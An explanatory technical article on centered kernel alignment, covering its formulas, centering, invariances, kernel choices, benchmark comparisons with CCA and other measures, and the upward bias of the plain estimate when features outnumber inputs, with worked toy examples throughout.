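# Centered kernel alignment and the timescales in a model's activations

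## What centered kernel alignment measures

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely two sets of features agree on which inputs are similar. Researchers use it mainly on neural networks, to compare two layers, two networks, or a network's activations and a simplified description of them. "Alignment" here refers to the angle between two tables of numbers, not to aligning AI systems with human aims. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all working on how to compare sets of features, with little exchange between the fields. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists CKA among the most widely used measures for neural networks.

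A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, called the layer's activations. A single one of these numbers is hard to interpret because it can vary with many unrelated things in the text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are quantities computed from the activations. They hope each feature tracks something a person could name, such as a mention of a city or a passage in the past tense.

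Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary. The dictionary is a matrix D whose columns are directions in the space of activations, typically more of them than that space has dimensions. The SAE's encoder, usually a single layer, turns a token's activations x into a code z, a vector with one value per feature, nearly all of them zero. The reconstruction, Dz, is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its value. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the training objective as the average over tokens of ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z), where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is a penalty that keeps z sparse.

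Some of the information in a model's activations changes slowly along the text. In a report on a flooded town, the subject stays the same for hundreds of tokens and the account of one rescue may fill a paragraph, while the current word changes at every step. Lubana and colleagues distinguish this slow-moving context from the fast-moving information that each new token adds. To find out which features in a dictionary follow the topic or event and which follow the current word, they split the activations into a slow part and a fast part and used CKA to score how closely the codes of several methods resemble each part.

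CKA can compare the slow part with an SAE's code without matching their columns. It first measures how similar tokens are to each other within each representation, then compares the two sets of similarities. Comparing columns directly would be awkward because the slow part has as many columns as the layer has numbers per token, an SAE's code can have many times more, and no column in one has an obvious match in the other.

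### From two matrices to one number

The matrices X and Y hold two representations of the same n tokens, with one row per token and one column per feature. Their rows must be in the same token order, but they can have different numbers of columns.

Each matrix yields a kernel matrix, a table with n rows and n columns whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of token i to token j. With the dot product as the similarity, the two tables are

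K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ,

and the score that comes out at the end is linear CKA. (Other similarity functions, or kernels, are possible.) However wide X and Y are, K and L have the same size, and a given cell refers to the same pair of tokens in both. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) accordingly describes CKA as a summary of whether two representations agree on how similar pairs of examples are.

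Centering comes next. It means subtracting from every feature its mean over the n tokens, and in matrix notation it is multiplication by the centering matrix

H = I − 11ᵀ/n,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. The matrix HX is X with every column mean at zero, and its kernel matrix is HKH. One can also get HKH from K without going back to the features: from each cell, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table.

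Now multiply the two centered tables cell by cell and add up the products. The total is large when both tables have large entries of the same sign in the same places. Divided by (n − 1)², it is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because these tables are symmetric, the trace of their product equals the sum of their cell-by-cell products. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) proposed HSIC as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. For dot products, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature in X and every feature in Y.

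HSIC has no fixed scale. Double every value in Y and it quadruples, although the tokens still resemble one another in the same pattern. Dividing by the HSIC of each table with itself removes the scale:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The factor (n − 1)² cancels, so some papers leave it out of HSIC. This estimate is biased; a debiased one leaves out each token's similarity to itself.

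CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables when each is treated as a single vector of n² numbers. Unlike an ordinary cosine, it cannot be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares. It reaches 1 only if the two tables are proportional (Lou, Mingard and colleagues, 2022, *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*). Linear CKA is 0 only if every feature in one set of activations is uncorrelated with every feature in the other (Josse and Holmes, 2013, *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence*).

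*On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, 2001) proposed using the cosine between two kernel matrices, without centering, to choose a kernel for a classification task. The ideal matrix has +1 where two examples share a label and −1 where they do not, and a good kernel's matrix makes a small angle with it. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) added the centering, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) applied the centered measure to neural networks. It is still in regular use in that field, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses it as one of three main measures.

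Statisticians have known linear CKA since the early 1970s as Escoufier's RV coefficient. Food scientists use it to compare, for example, tasters' descriptions of a set of wines with chemical measurements of the same wines. Josse and Holmes remark that the literature on kernel measures seems to have overlooked the RV coefficient. Neuroscientists use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis, which becomes equivalent to CKA with an added centering step.

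### The linear form

With dot products there is a shorter route to the same number. If X and Y are already centered,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The step from one formula to the other rests on the identity tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖². Its left side compares two tables of tokens, and its right side compares features with features. In practice this saves a great deal of memory. For 100,000 tokens a kernel matrix would have ten billion cells, whereas XᵀY has only one row per feature of X and one column per feature of Y.

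Suppose each side has a single feature, x on one and y on the other. All three matrices then shrink to single numbers and the formula becomes

CKA = (x·y)² / ((x·x)(y·y)).

For centered features this is r², the square of the correlation coefficient. A correlation of 0.5 gives a CKA score of 0.25, so scores can look low to a reader used to correlations. Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature compared with its own negative scores 1.

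### Four tokens by hand

Imagine a text of four tokens, two on one topic and two on another. A slow feature that follows the topic has the values (1, 1, −1, −1). A fast feature, which flips at every token, has the values (1, −1, 1, −1). A mixed feature has the values (3, 1, −1, −3), which is twice the slow feature plus the fast one. All three have mean zero already, so their kernel matrices need no centering:

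```
slow               fast               mixed
 1  1 -1 -1         1 -1  1 -1         9  3 -3 -9
 1  1 -1 -1        -1  1 -1  1         3  1 -1 -3
-1 -1  1  1         1 -1  1 -1        -3 -1  1  3
-1 -1  1  1        -1  1 -1  1        -9 -3  3  9
```

Multiplying the slow table by the fast one, cell by cell, gives equal numbers of +1s and −1s, so the total and the score are both 0. For the slow and mixed tables, the total is 64. Read as vectors, the slow table has length 4 and the mixed one has length 20, so the score is 64/(4 × 20) = 0.8. For the fast and mixed tables, the total is 16 and the score is 16/80 = 0.2. The dot product of the slow and mixed features is 8, so the one-feature formula also gives 8²/(4 × 20) = 0.8.

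For a single feature made of these two ingredients, the scores 0.8 and 0.2 are shares that add up to 1, so the mixed feature is 80 percent slow. Scores for a code with more columns can't be read this way. Suppose a code Y has the slow feature in one column and the fast feature in another, and X is the slow feature alone. Then XᵀY is (4, 0), with squared norm 16; ‖XᵀX‖ is 4; and YᵀY has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32. The score is 16/(4 × √32), or 0.71. Y also scores 0.71 with the fast feature, so the two scores add up to 1.41.

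This code contains the slow feature exactly, in its own column. The score is below 1 because the code also separates tokens that the slow feature does not. For example, tokens 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1 in the slow table and 0 in the code's. Adding more unrelated features lowers the score further. If a code consists of k uncorrelated, equally large features, including the slow one, its score with the slow feature is 1/√k, which is 0.1 for a hundred features. A code can therefore have a low score with the slow part of a model's activations even when all the slow information is present and easy to read off, if that information makes up a small part of the differences between tokens.

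Linear CKA can be zero even when one feature completely determines the other. The feature (1, −1, −1, 1) is 1 wherever the mixed feature is 3 or −3, and −1 wherever the mixed feature is 1 or −1, so the mixed feature determines it. Yet their dot product is 3 − 1 + 1 − 3 = 0, and linear CKA is 0, because the dot product measures only linear relationships. Kornblith and colleagues note that for universal kernels, a richer class, an HSIC of zero does imply independence.

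### What centering removes

Adding 10 to every value of the slow and fast features gives (11, 11, 9, 9) and (11, 9, 11, 9). Topic and word are as unrelated as before, but the dot product of the two features is now 400 and each has a squared length of 404, so the uncentered score rises from 0 to 400²/404², or 0.98. The score is high because every entry in both kernel matrices is now near 100, between 81 and 121. Even an offset of 1 would raise the uncentered score from 0 to 0.25.

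Centering undoes this exactly. The top left cell of the new slow table is 121, its row and column each have mean 110, and the whole table has mean 100. The centered value is 121 − 110 − 110 + 100 = 1, which is the cell's original value. The other cells return to their original values in the same way, so the score is 0 again.

The case is relevant to SAE codes, which have built-in offsets. In the common ReLU version, the encoder sets negative values to zero, so every feature that is ever active has a positive mean.

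An offset can also lower a score. Cortes and colleagues give an example with points at two places in the plane, one for each label, and the kernel x·x′ + 1. The points are perfectly separable, and the centered alignment between the kernel and the labels is 1. When the two groups are equally large, the uncentered alignment is only 0.71, because the added 1 puts an offset into the kernel that the labels do not have. They also tested on real data whether kernels with higher alignment give more accurate predictors. On a classification task called splice, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without, so choosing kernels by the uncentered score would have favored the worse ones. Centering helped less on four other data sets, and on two of those it made almost no difference (0.944 against 0.939 on one). Centering can also leave a score unchanged. *Stimulus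 symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) derives both versions for a family of four-neuron representations, and for one pair of them the raw and centered scores are both √(2/3), about 0.82. How much centering matters depends on how large the means are relative to the differences between inputs, which is seldom known in advance.

CKA requires centering the features themselves. Cortes and colleagues considered subtracting a single grand mean from all the cells of each table instead, as one would when correlating two lists of numbers, but rejected that definition because it does not center the features behind the cells. In the four-token example, comparing the original slow feature with a copy of itself shifted by 10 gives a score of 0.07 when only each table's grand mean is subtracted, and 1 when the features are centered.

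Centering can remove slow content from the score, because a feature with the same value on every token in the sample becomes a column of zeros. If the sample is a single document, the document's overall topic may be such a feature, however strongly the activations represent it. It then affects the score only if the sample also includes documents on other topics.

### Which changes leave the score alone

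Josse and Holmes list three changes to a representation that do not affect linear CKA: a shift (which centering removes), a rotation, and a uniform rescaling. Rotations here include reflections and any reordering of the columns. All of these changes preserve the dot products between centered tokens, up to a common factor. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes CKA geometrically, as discarding the position of the cloud of points and retaining all of its inner-product geometry.

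Stretching a single direction is another matter. The table gives the scores of several versions of the two-column code.

| Columns of the code | Score with slow | Score with fast |
|---|---|---|
| slow, fast | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| the same, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| the same, both columns times 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| slow times 3, fast | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| slow, fast times 3 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| slow, a second copy of slow, fast | 0.89 | 0.45 |

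The rotated code has columns proportional to (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0). Neither column follows the topic or flips at every token, and each has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the slow feature. Rotation leaves the CKA score unchanged. CKA describes a code as a whole and doesn't show whether its individual features mean anything, though finding meaningful features is the main reason to train an SAE.

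With the slow column multiplied by a and the fast one by b, the score with the slow feature is a²/√(a⁴ + b⁴), so a modest change in relative size goes a long way. Kornblith and colleagues' rewriting of linear CKA shows this in general. Let the centered table K have eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and L have eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

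Each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along one direction. Every pair of directions contributes according to how well the two align, weighted by the product of their eigenvalues, so a few directions with large variance can determine the result. Multiplying the values in a column by three, when that column is uncorrelated with the rest, multiplies its eigenvalue by nine. Duplicating a column has a similar effect, as *Contravariance Theory* also notes, because it doubles the eigenvalue. A dictionary that uses several near-identical features for one topic will score as more topical than one that uses a single feature, even though its code contains no more information.

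Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear transformation of the features cannot distinguish between any two representations that have as many linearly independent features as there are inputs. A wide dictionary and a modest sample of tokens could easily meet that condition. Avoiding this problem requires a measure that is sensitive to stretching, so the result depends on how the data are prepared. If every feature is first rescaled to unit variance, as many analysts do by habit, the code that scored 0.99 with the slow feature scores 0.71.

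Reordering the tokens doesn't change the score either, provided the order changes in the same way on both sides. If we read the four tokens in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the slow feature becomes (1, −1, 1, −1) and the fast one becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), but every score above stays the same. The formula doesn't use time, so when a code scores high against a "slow" matrix, the slowness comes entirely from how someone constructed that matrix.

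## Matching the layers of networks trained twice

CKA became a standard measure in machine learning because it passed a test with a known answer. When researchers train the same network twice from different random starting weights, the individual units usually differ, but the third layer of one copy should still do much the same job as the third layer of the other. Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures by scoring each layer of one network against every layer of the other and checking whether its counterpart got the highest score.

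The experiment used ten copies of a small convolutional network, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On average, the copies classified 89.4 percent of images correctly. Each network has nine layers, not counting the output layer, so a random guess would find a layer's counterpart in another copy about 11 percent of the time.

| Measure | Counterpart found (%) |
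|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 |

Linear CKA made almost no mistakes. The three CCA methods, which earlier work had used for the same purpose, did about as well as guessing, and one version did much worse. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the final division, found only 22.2 percent of the matching layers. Without that division, a layer with large activations tends to get a high score with every other layer.

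### Why CCA did so badly

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower matrix has no directions left. The score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. Since the weights can be as large as necessary, a direction with tiny variance counts as much as one with large variance. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first drops the directions with the least variance, then treats the rest equally. Kornblith and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance. They also tried other thresholds, but none correctly matched the layers of the two networks.

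The mean squared version of CCA can be written as

Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p,

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the eigenvectors of the two centered kernel matrices and p is the number of features in the narrower representation. Linear CKA has the same double sum, but multiplies every term by both eigenvalues, λᵢ and μⱼ. Linear regression comes in between. It measures how much of the variance in X a linear fit from Y can explain, which amounts to weighting the terms by X's eigenvalues alone. In the layer-matching test, accuracy was 10.6 percent with no weighting, 45.4 percent with weighting on one side and 99.3 percent with weighting on both.

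A small example with eight tokens shows how far the three can disagree. The tokens cover every combination of topic (flood or football), part of speech (noun or verb) and capitalization (yes or no), with each property coded as 1 or −1. Network A's two features are the topic multiplied by 3 and the part of speech. Network B's are the topic multiplied by 3 and the capitalization, so the networks share only the topic.

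CCA finds one perfect correlation and one of zero, so its score is 0.5. SVCCA with the 99 percent threshold keeps both features and also gives 0.5. The topic makes up nine tenths of the variance in A, so regression gives 0.9. The eigenvalues are in the ratio 9 to 1, so linear CKA is 81/82, or 0.99. All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. CCA gives the share of features in common, while CKA depends almost entirely on the largest feature.

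Kornblith and colleagues had evidence that the directions of greatest variance are the ones that recur when a network is trained twice. When they plotted images along the top two directions in the same layer of two separately trained networks, the plots looked alike. If the networks also have many low-variance directions that differ between them, a measure that counts all directions equally will hide this similarity.

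The theorem about invertible linear maps also applies to CCA, so CCA can't distinguish representations with as many independent features as inputs. With n independent features on n inputs, every other feature of the inputs is a weighted sum of those n features, so an invertible map can turn one such representation into any other. In the eight-token example, seven independent centered features would be enough for a perfect CCA score with any other representation. CCA failed on the image classifiers even though they were well below this limit. Their widest layers have 16,384 values per image (16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid), and the comparison used the 50,000 training images.

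The results were less one-sided for transformers, the architecture of most current language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, the part that reads the English text, on 75,804 tokens. They took activations at four points in each sublayer. Depending on the point, the mean squared version of CCA matched sublayers correctly in 87.8 to 95.3 percent of cases, and linear CKA in 73.6 to 95.6 percent. CCA was more accurate at three of the four points. One likely reason is that there were far more tokens than features. The nearly perfect result that made linear CKA popular comes from image classifiers, and this test gives much weaker grounds for preferring it on a language model's tokens.

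However, CCA missed information in the sizes of the transformers' features about which sublayer they came from. At one step, the network multiplies each feature by a learned factor. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 95.6 percent after this step, while CCA's stayed at 87.8 percent because rescaling the features doesn't affect CCA.

### Choosing a kernel

The most common alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel,

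k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

The kernel is 1 for two identical tokens and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With a small σ, only very close tokens count as similar, and the kernel is close to 0 at both moderate and huge distances. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged. The table of results lists bandwidths as these fractions.

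For the eight tokens, the score between networks A and B depends heavily on this choice:

| Kernel | Score of A with B |
|---|---|
| RBF, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.34 |
| RBF, bandwidth 0.2 | 0.58 |
| RBF, bandwidth 0.4 | 0.94 |
| RBF, bandwidth 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Linear | 0.99 |
| CKNNA, 1 neighbor | 0 |
| CKNNA, 3 neighbors | 0.98 |

In network A, the closest tokens share a topic and a part of speech. In network B, they share a topic and capitalization. A narrow RBF kernel compares these small groups, which mostly differ between the networks, while a wide one compares the two topic groups, which are the same in both.

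The scores always approach the linear score as the bandwidth σ grows. When σ is large, u = ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²) is small, and exp(−u) is roughly 1 − u. The 1 is the same in every cell, so centering removes it. The squared distance ‖x − y‖² equals ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. The first two terms each depend on only one token, so they are constant along a row or column of the table, and centering removes them too. This leaves x·y/σ², which is the linear kernel times a constant factor that doesn't affect CKA.

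Alvarez (2026) shows in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* how quickly the RBF score approaches the linear score as the bandwidth σ grows. Here σ is measured in median distances, and ρ is the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance. Once σ is at least half of ρ, the two scores differ by at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², so doubling the bandwidth cuts the bound to a quarter. In the eight-token example, ρ is only 1.05, so the RBF score is already close to the linear score at a bandwidth of 0.8. A sample with a few very distant tokens has a larger ρ and may need a much larger bandwidth before the two scores agree.

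Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear kernel by default. In the transformers, however, the results differed after the residual connection, where a sublayer's output is added to its input. There, RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 found 98.1 percent of the corresponding layers, while linear CKA found 73.6 percent.

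The cosine kernel divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths. This is the same as scaling every token's activations to length 1 and then using the linear kernel, so it discards how large the activations are and keeps only their direction. Lubana and colleagues used it to compare codes with slow and fast activations. In the earlier four-token example, the fast ingredient affects only the lengths, so the mixed feature (3, 1, −1, −3) becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), which is exactly the slow feature. Its score with the slow feature rises from 0.8 to 1, and its score with the fast feature drops from 0.2 to 0.

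Unlike the linear kernel, the cosine kernel also depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to the mixed feature makes all four values positive, so every pair of tokens has a cosine of 1. Centering then turns every entry in the table into zero, which leaves the score undefined. Subtracting the mean from the features before taking cosines prevents this, but it is a different calculation from centering the table afterwards, and the term "cosine CKA" alone could refer to either.

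*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) introduced a variant of CKA restricted to near neighbors, called centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA). It compares the two tables as CKA does, but includes the cell for tokens i and j only if j is among the k nearest neighbors of i in both representations. As k grows to cover the whole sample, the score becomes ordinary CKA. With a small k, it depends mainly on whether tokens have the same nearest neighbors in both representations. In the eight-token example, every token's single nearest neighbor differs between networks A and B, so CKNNA with k = 1 is 0. With k = 3, each token's neighbors in both networks are the other three tokens on the same topic, and the score is 0.98.

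This choice has changed the answer to a research question. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that image models and language models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, and the trend it reported was stronger at smaller k. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images and corrected the scores for the similarity expected by chance. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA score with image models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for CKNNA stayed near 0.87. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth showed no alignment after the correction. The authors conclude that the models' representations become more similar in which inputs are neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors are.

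Neighbor-based scores also have a weakness, because which points count as neighbors depends on what else is in the sample. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used a related score, the share of nearest neighbors that two models have in common, and found that the relationship between this score and language performance weakens as the pool of possible neighbors grows.

### Does a network use its largest directions?

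If the next layer of network A uses only the part of speech, then A and B differ in the only feature that affects A's output, but their linear CKA is still 0.99. Canatar and Pehlevan, in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as the counterpart of CCA's fault. CCA ignores how much variance a direction has, while deleting low-variance directions barely changes CKA, even if those directions are important.

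One reply is that training favors large directions. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the input directions with the most variance, at least in simple linear models. Canatar and Pehlevan make a similar point about kernel regression, which first learns the parts of a task that lie along large eigenvalues and needs more examples to learn the rest. These results make it likely that large directions matter, but small ones may matter too, because a later layer can amplify them.

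Kornblith and colleagues also found some direct evidence. In the next-to-last layer of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, two copies shared about ten directions, which is the number of classes. They also built networks with each layer repeated several times. At eight times the depth, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, as measured by linear CKA. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers were adding little. Here, at least, layers with a high score did have the same usable information.

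Canatar and Pehlevan's own results are more mixed. They trained 48 image classifiers with different settings and kept the 36 that got more than 95 percent of the training images right. They then measured the CKA score between each network's activations and the correct labels. On test images, this score had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. But one network whose last two layers scored nearly 1 on the training images got only 75.2 percent of test images right, compared with 94.7 percent for the best network.

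*Contravariance Theory* proves that a linear CKA score close enough to 1 rules out large differences between two sets of activations. One can then rotate and rescale one set so that it nearly coincides with the other, and predict one from the other by ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. However, a good linear prediction can go with a low CKA score. A score of 0.99 isn't always close enough to 1 to rule out large differences. Networks A and B have that score, but a tenth of A's variance, including one whole feature, can't be predicted from B.

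Reporting regression or CCA alongside CKA makes sense whenever small directions might matter and there are enough tokens. Kornblith and colleagues also describe a family of measures between the three, based on CCA with adjustable penalties, but they found it less useful for exploration because someone has to choose the penalties.

### How CKA compares with other measures

Later studies have used other tests with known answers. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether a measure could identify which of six vision architectures had produced a set of activations. They compared the activations with those from a copy of each candidate. Linear CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every network they tested, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high. Linear regression made several mistakes. For some layers of ResNet18, which has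 no recurrent connections, the best match was a recurrent network.

The broadest comparison is *ReSi*, a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), who have since extended it to SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The benchmark puts 24 measures through six tests on language, vision and graph networks. No measure does well everywhere. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

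One of the six tests resembles the layer-matching test and checks whether layers near each other in a network get higher scores than layers far apart. In the detailed results for BERT, an older language model, the correlation between score and closeness is 0.96 for CKA and 1.00 for projection-weighted CCA. For ResNet18, an image classifier, it is 0.87 for CKA and 0.11 for projection-weighted CCA. CCA works on text and fails on images, as it did in 2019.

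CKA ranks first overall on the language tests but does poorly on some of them. One test uses BERT models that learned to rely to different degrees on a planted clue to the right answer, and checks how well each measure separates these groups. CKA scores 0.38 out of 1, while the best neighbor-based measures score 0.64. The language tests compare whole sentences, usually with one vector each, so they don't directly show which measure is best for comparing individual tokens.

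*From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested new measures on the same benchmark and a second one, and likewise reported that performance depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) compared how well measures separate families of models. Measures that allow only restricted ways of matching two representations, such as rotations, did better than those that allow any linear map. The paper cautions that this test assumes models from the same family should resemble each other most, which need not be true.

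The choice of measure may matter less than the choice of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. They used CKA, representational similarity analysis and Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best fits one representation to another. Relative to each measure's own scale, trained speech models had an advantage of the same order of magnitude over simple descriptions of the sound spectrum on all three. On representational similarity analysis, the measure used for most of the study, the advantage was 0.0545. Replacing some vowels with others, without changing their number, shifted this advantage by 0.146 on average, while changing the number of vowels made almost no difference. An analyst comparing token activations makes the corresponding choice when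 deciding which tokens to include, before computing any kernel.

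## Random matrices and brain scans: high scores from too many features

CKA can give a high score to two unrelated sets of features when there are few inputs and many features. Brain researchers usually have data like this, as does anyone who compares a short text's activations with an SAE's code. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the effect on random numbers and then on brain recordings of people looking at pictures.

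### Two random matrices

Murphy and colleagues filled a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with independent random numbers. They compared it with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The matrices in each pair were unrelated, and debiased CKA correctly stayed at zero. Biased CKA, the plain estimate, rose with the number of columns.

The rise follows an approximation from genomics, where a few tissue samples may come with thousands of measurements each. Murphy and colleagues take it from Smilde, Kiers and colleagues, in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data*. For N inputs and two sets of P₁ and P₂ independent features,

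CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (N + 1)/P₁)(1 + (N + 1)/P₂)).

With the first matrix fixed at 1,024 columns, this gives 0.07 when the second has 10 columns, 0.50 when it has 1,024 and 0.71 when it has 250,000. Adding more columns to the second matrix would barely raise the score, because the first factor under the root stays at about 2. The score gets close to 1 only if both matrices have many more columns than rows.

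The high scores come from the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which holds each input's similarity to itself. With P random features of variance 1, that similarity is a sum of P squares, or about P. The similarity between two different inputs is a sum of P positive and negative products that mostly cancel, leaving a number about √P in size. With 2,304 features, the diagonal entries are about 2,304 and the others about 48 in size, so the matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity. If the other kernel matrix is too, the score is high only because every input is similar to itself.

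Counting cells gives the formula. When we multiply the two tables cell by cell, each of the N diagonal cells adds about P₁P₂, and the rest cancel on average, so the total is NP₁P₂. In the first table, the squares of the diagonal cells add up to about N(P₁² + 2P₁) for normally distributed numbers, and those of the other N(N − 1) cells to about N(N − 1)P₁. Together they make NP₁(P₁ + N + 1). The second table works the same way, and dividing NP₁P₂ by the square root of the product of these two sums gives the approximation. (This ignores centering, which makes little difference unless N is small.)

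Now take a layer with 2,304 values per token and an SAE with 16,384 features. If both contained only independent random numbers, 100 tokens would give a score of

1 / √((1 + 101/2,304)(1 + 101/16,384)) = 0.98.

Someone who didn't know about the bias could easily take this as proof that the SAE had captured the layer almost perfectly. More tokens bring the score down, but slowly:

| Tokens | Biased CKA expected from random numbers |
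|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 |

### Why real activations are inflated less

Many real features vary together, and a few directions often hold much of the variance. The bias therefore depends on the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the centered kernel matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective dimension is k. If one eigenvalue is far larger than all the others, it is close to 1, however many features there are.

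Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact result. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its inputs no longer match those of the other, and compute biased CKA. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the score is

√(d₁d₂) / (N − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two effective dimensions. Statisticians already knew this result for the RV coefficient. With 100 tokens, an effective dimension can't exceed 99. Random matrices with 2,304 and 16,384 columns have effective dimensions of about 95 and 98, which gives 0.98 again. If the activations had an effective dimension of 10 and the code one of 40, the average would be only 0.20.

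The four-token example is small enough to check by hand. The slow feature separates tokens 1 and 2 from tokens 3 and 4. The fast feature also splits the tokens into two pairs. There are three ways to do that, all equally likely after shuffling. One matches the slow feature's split and scores 1, and the other two score 0, so the average is 1/3. The formula also gives 1/3, because both effective dimensions are 1 and N − 1 is 3.

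An SAE's code may benefit less from this than the activations do. If two tokens rarely activate the same features, their similarity is close to zero, while each token's similarity to itself is not. The kernel matrix is then nearly diagonal even though each token has only a few active features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also computes biased and debiased CKA on sparse features but interprets neither, because training features to be sparse and non-negative strongly affects their geometry.

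The bias also affects representations that really are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves this for representations that share part of their signal and otherwise consist of independent noise. For a fixed number of inputs, biased CKA tends to 1 as both representations get wider, whatever the true score. With enough features, a true score of 0.25 could come out as 0.9 or more.

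Two scores are hard to compare if their matrices differ in effective dimension. Filtering activations into slow and fast parts can change their effective dimension. If the two parts differ, a code unrelated to either would tend to score higher with the part that has the higher effective dimension.

### Leaving out the diagonal

Since the diagonal causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to leave it out. Smilde and colleagues did this for the RV coefficient. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, had already published an unbiased estimate of HSIC that works with any kernel. They wanted it for choosing which features to give a classifier. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentered kernel matrices with zeros on the diagonal. The estimate is

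[ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (N − 2) ] / (N(N − 3)).

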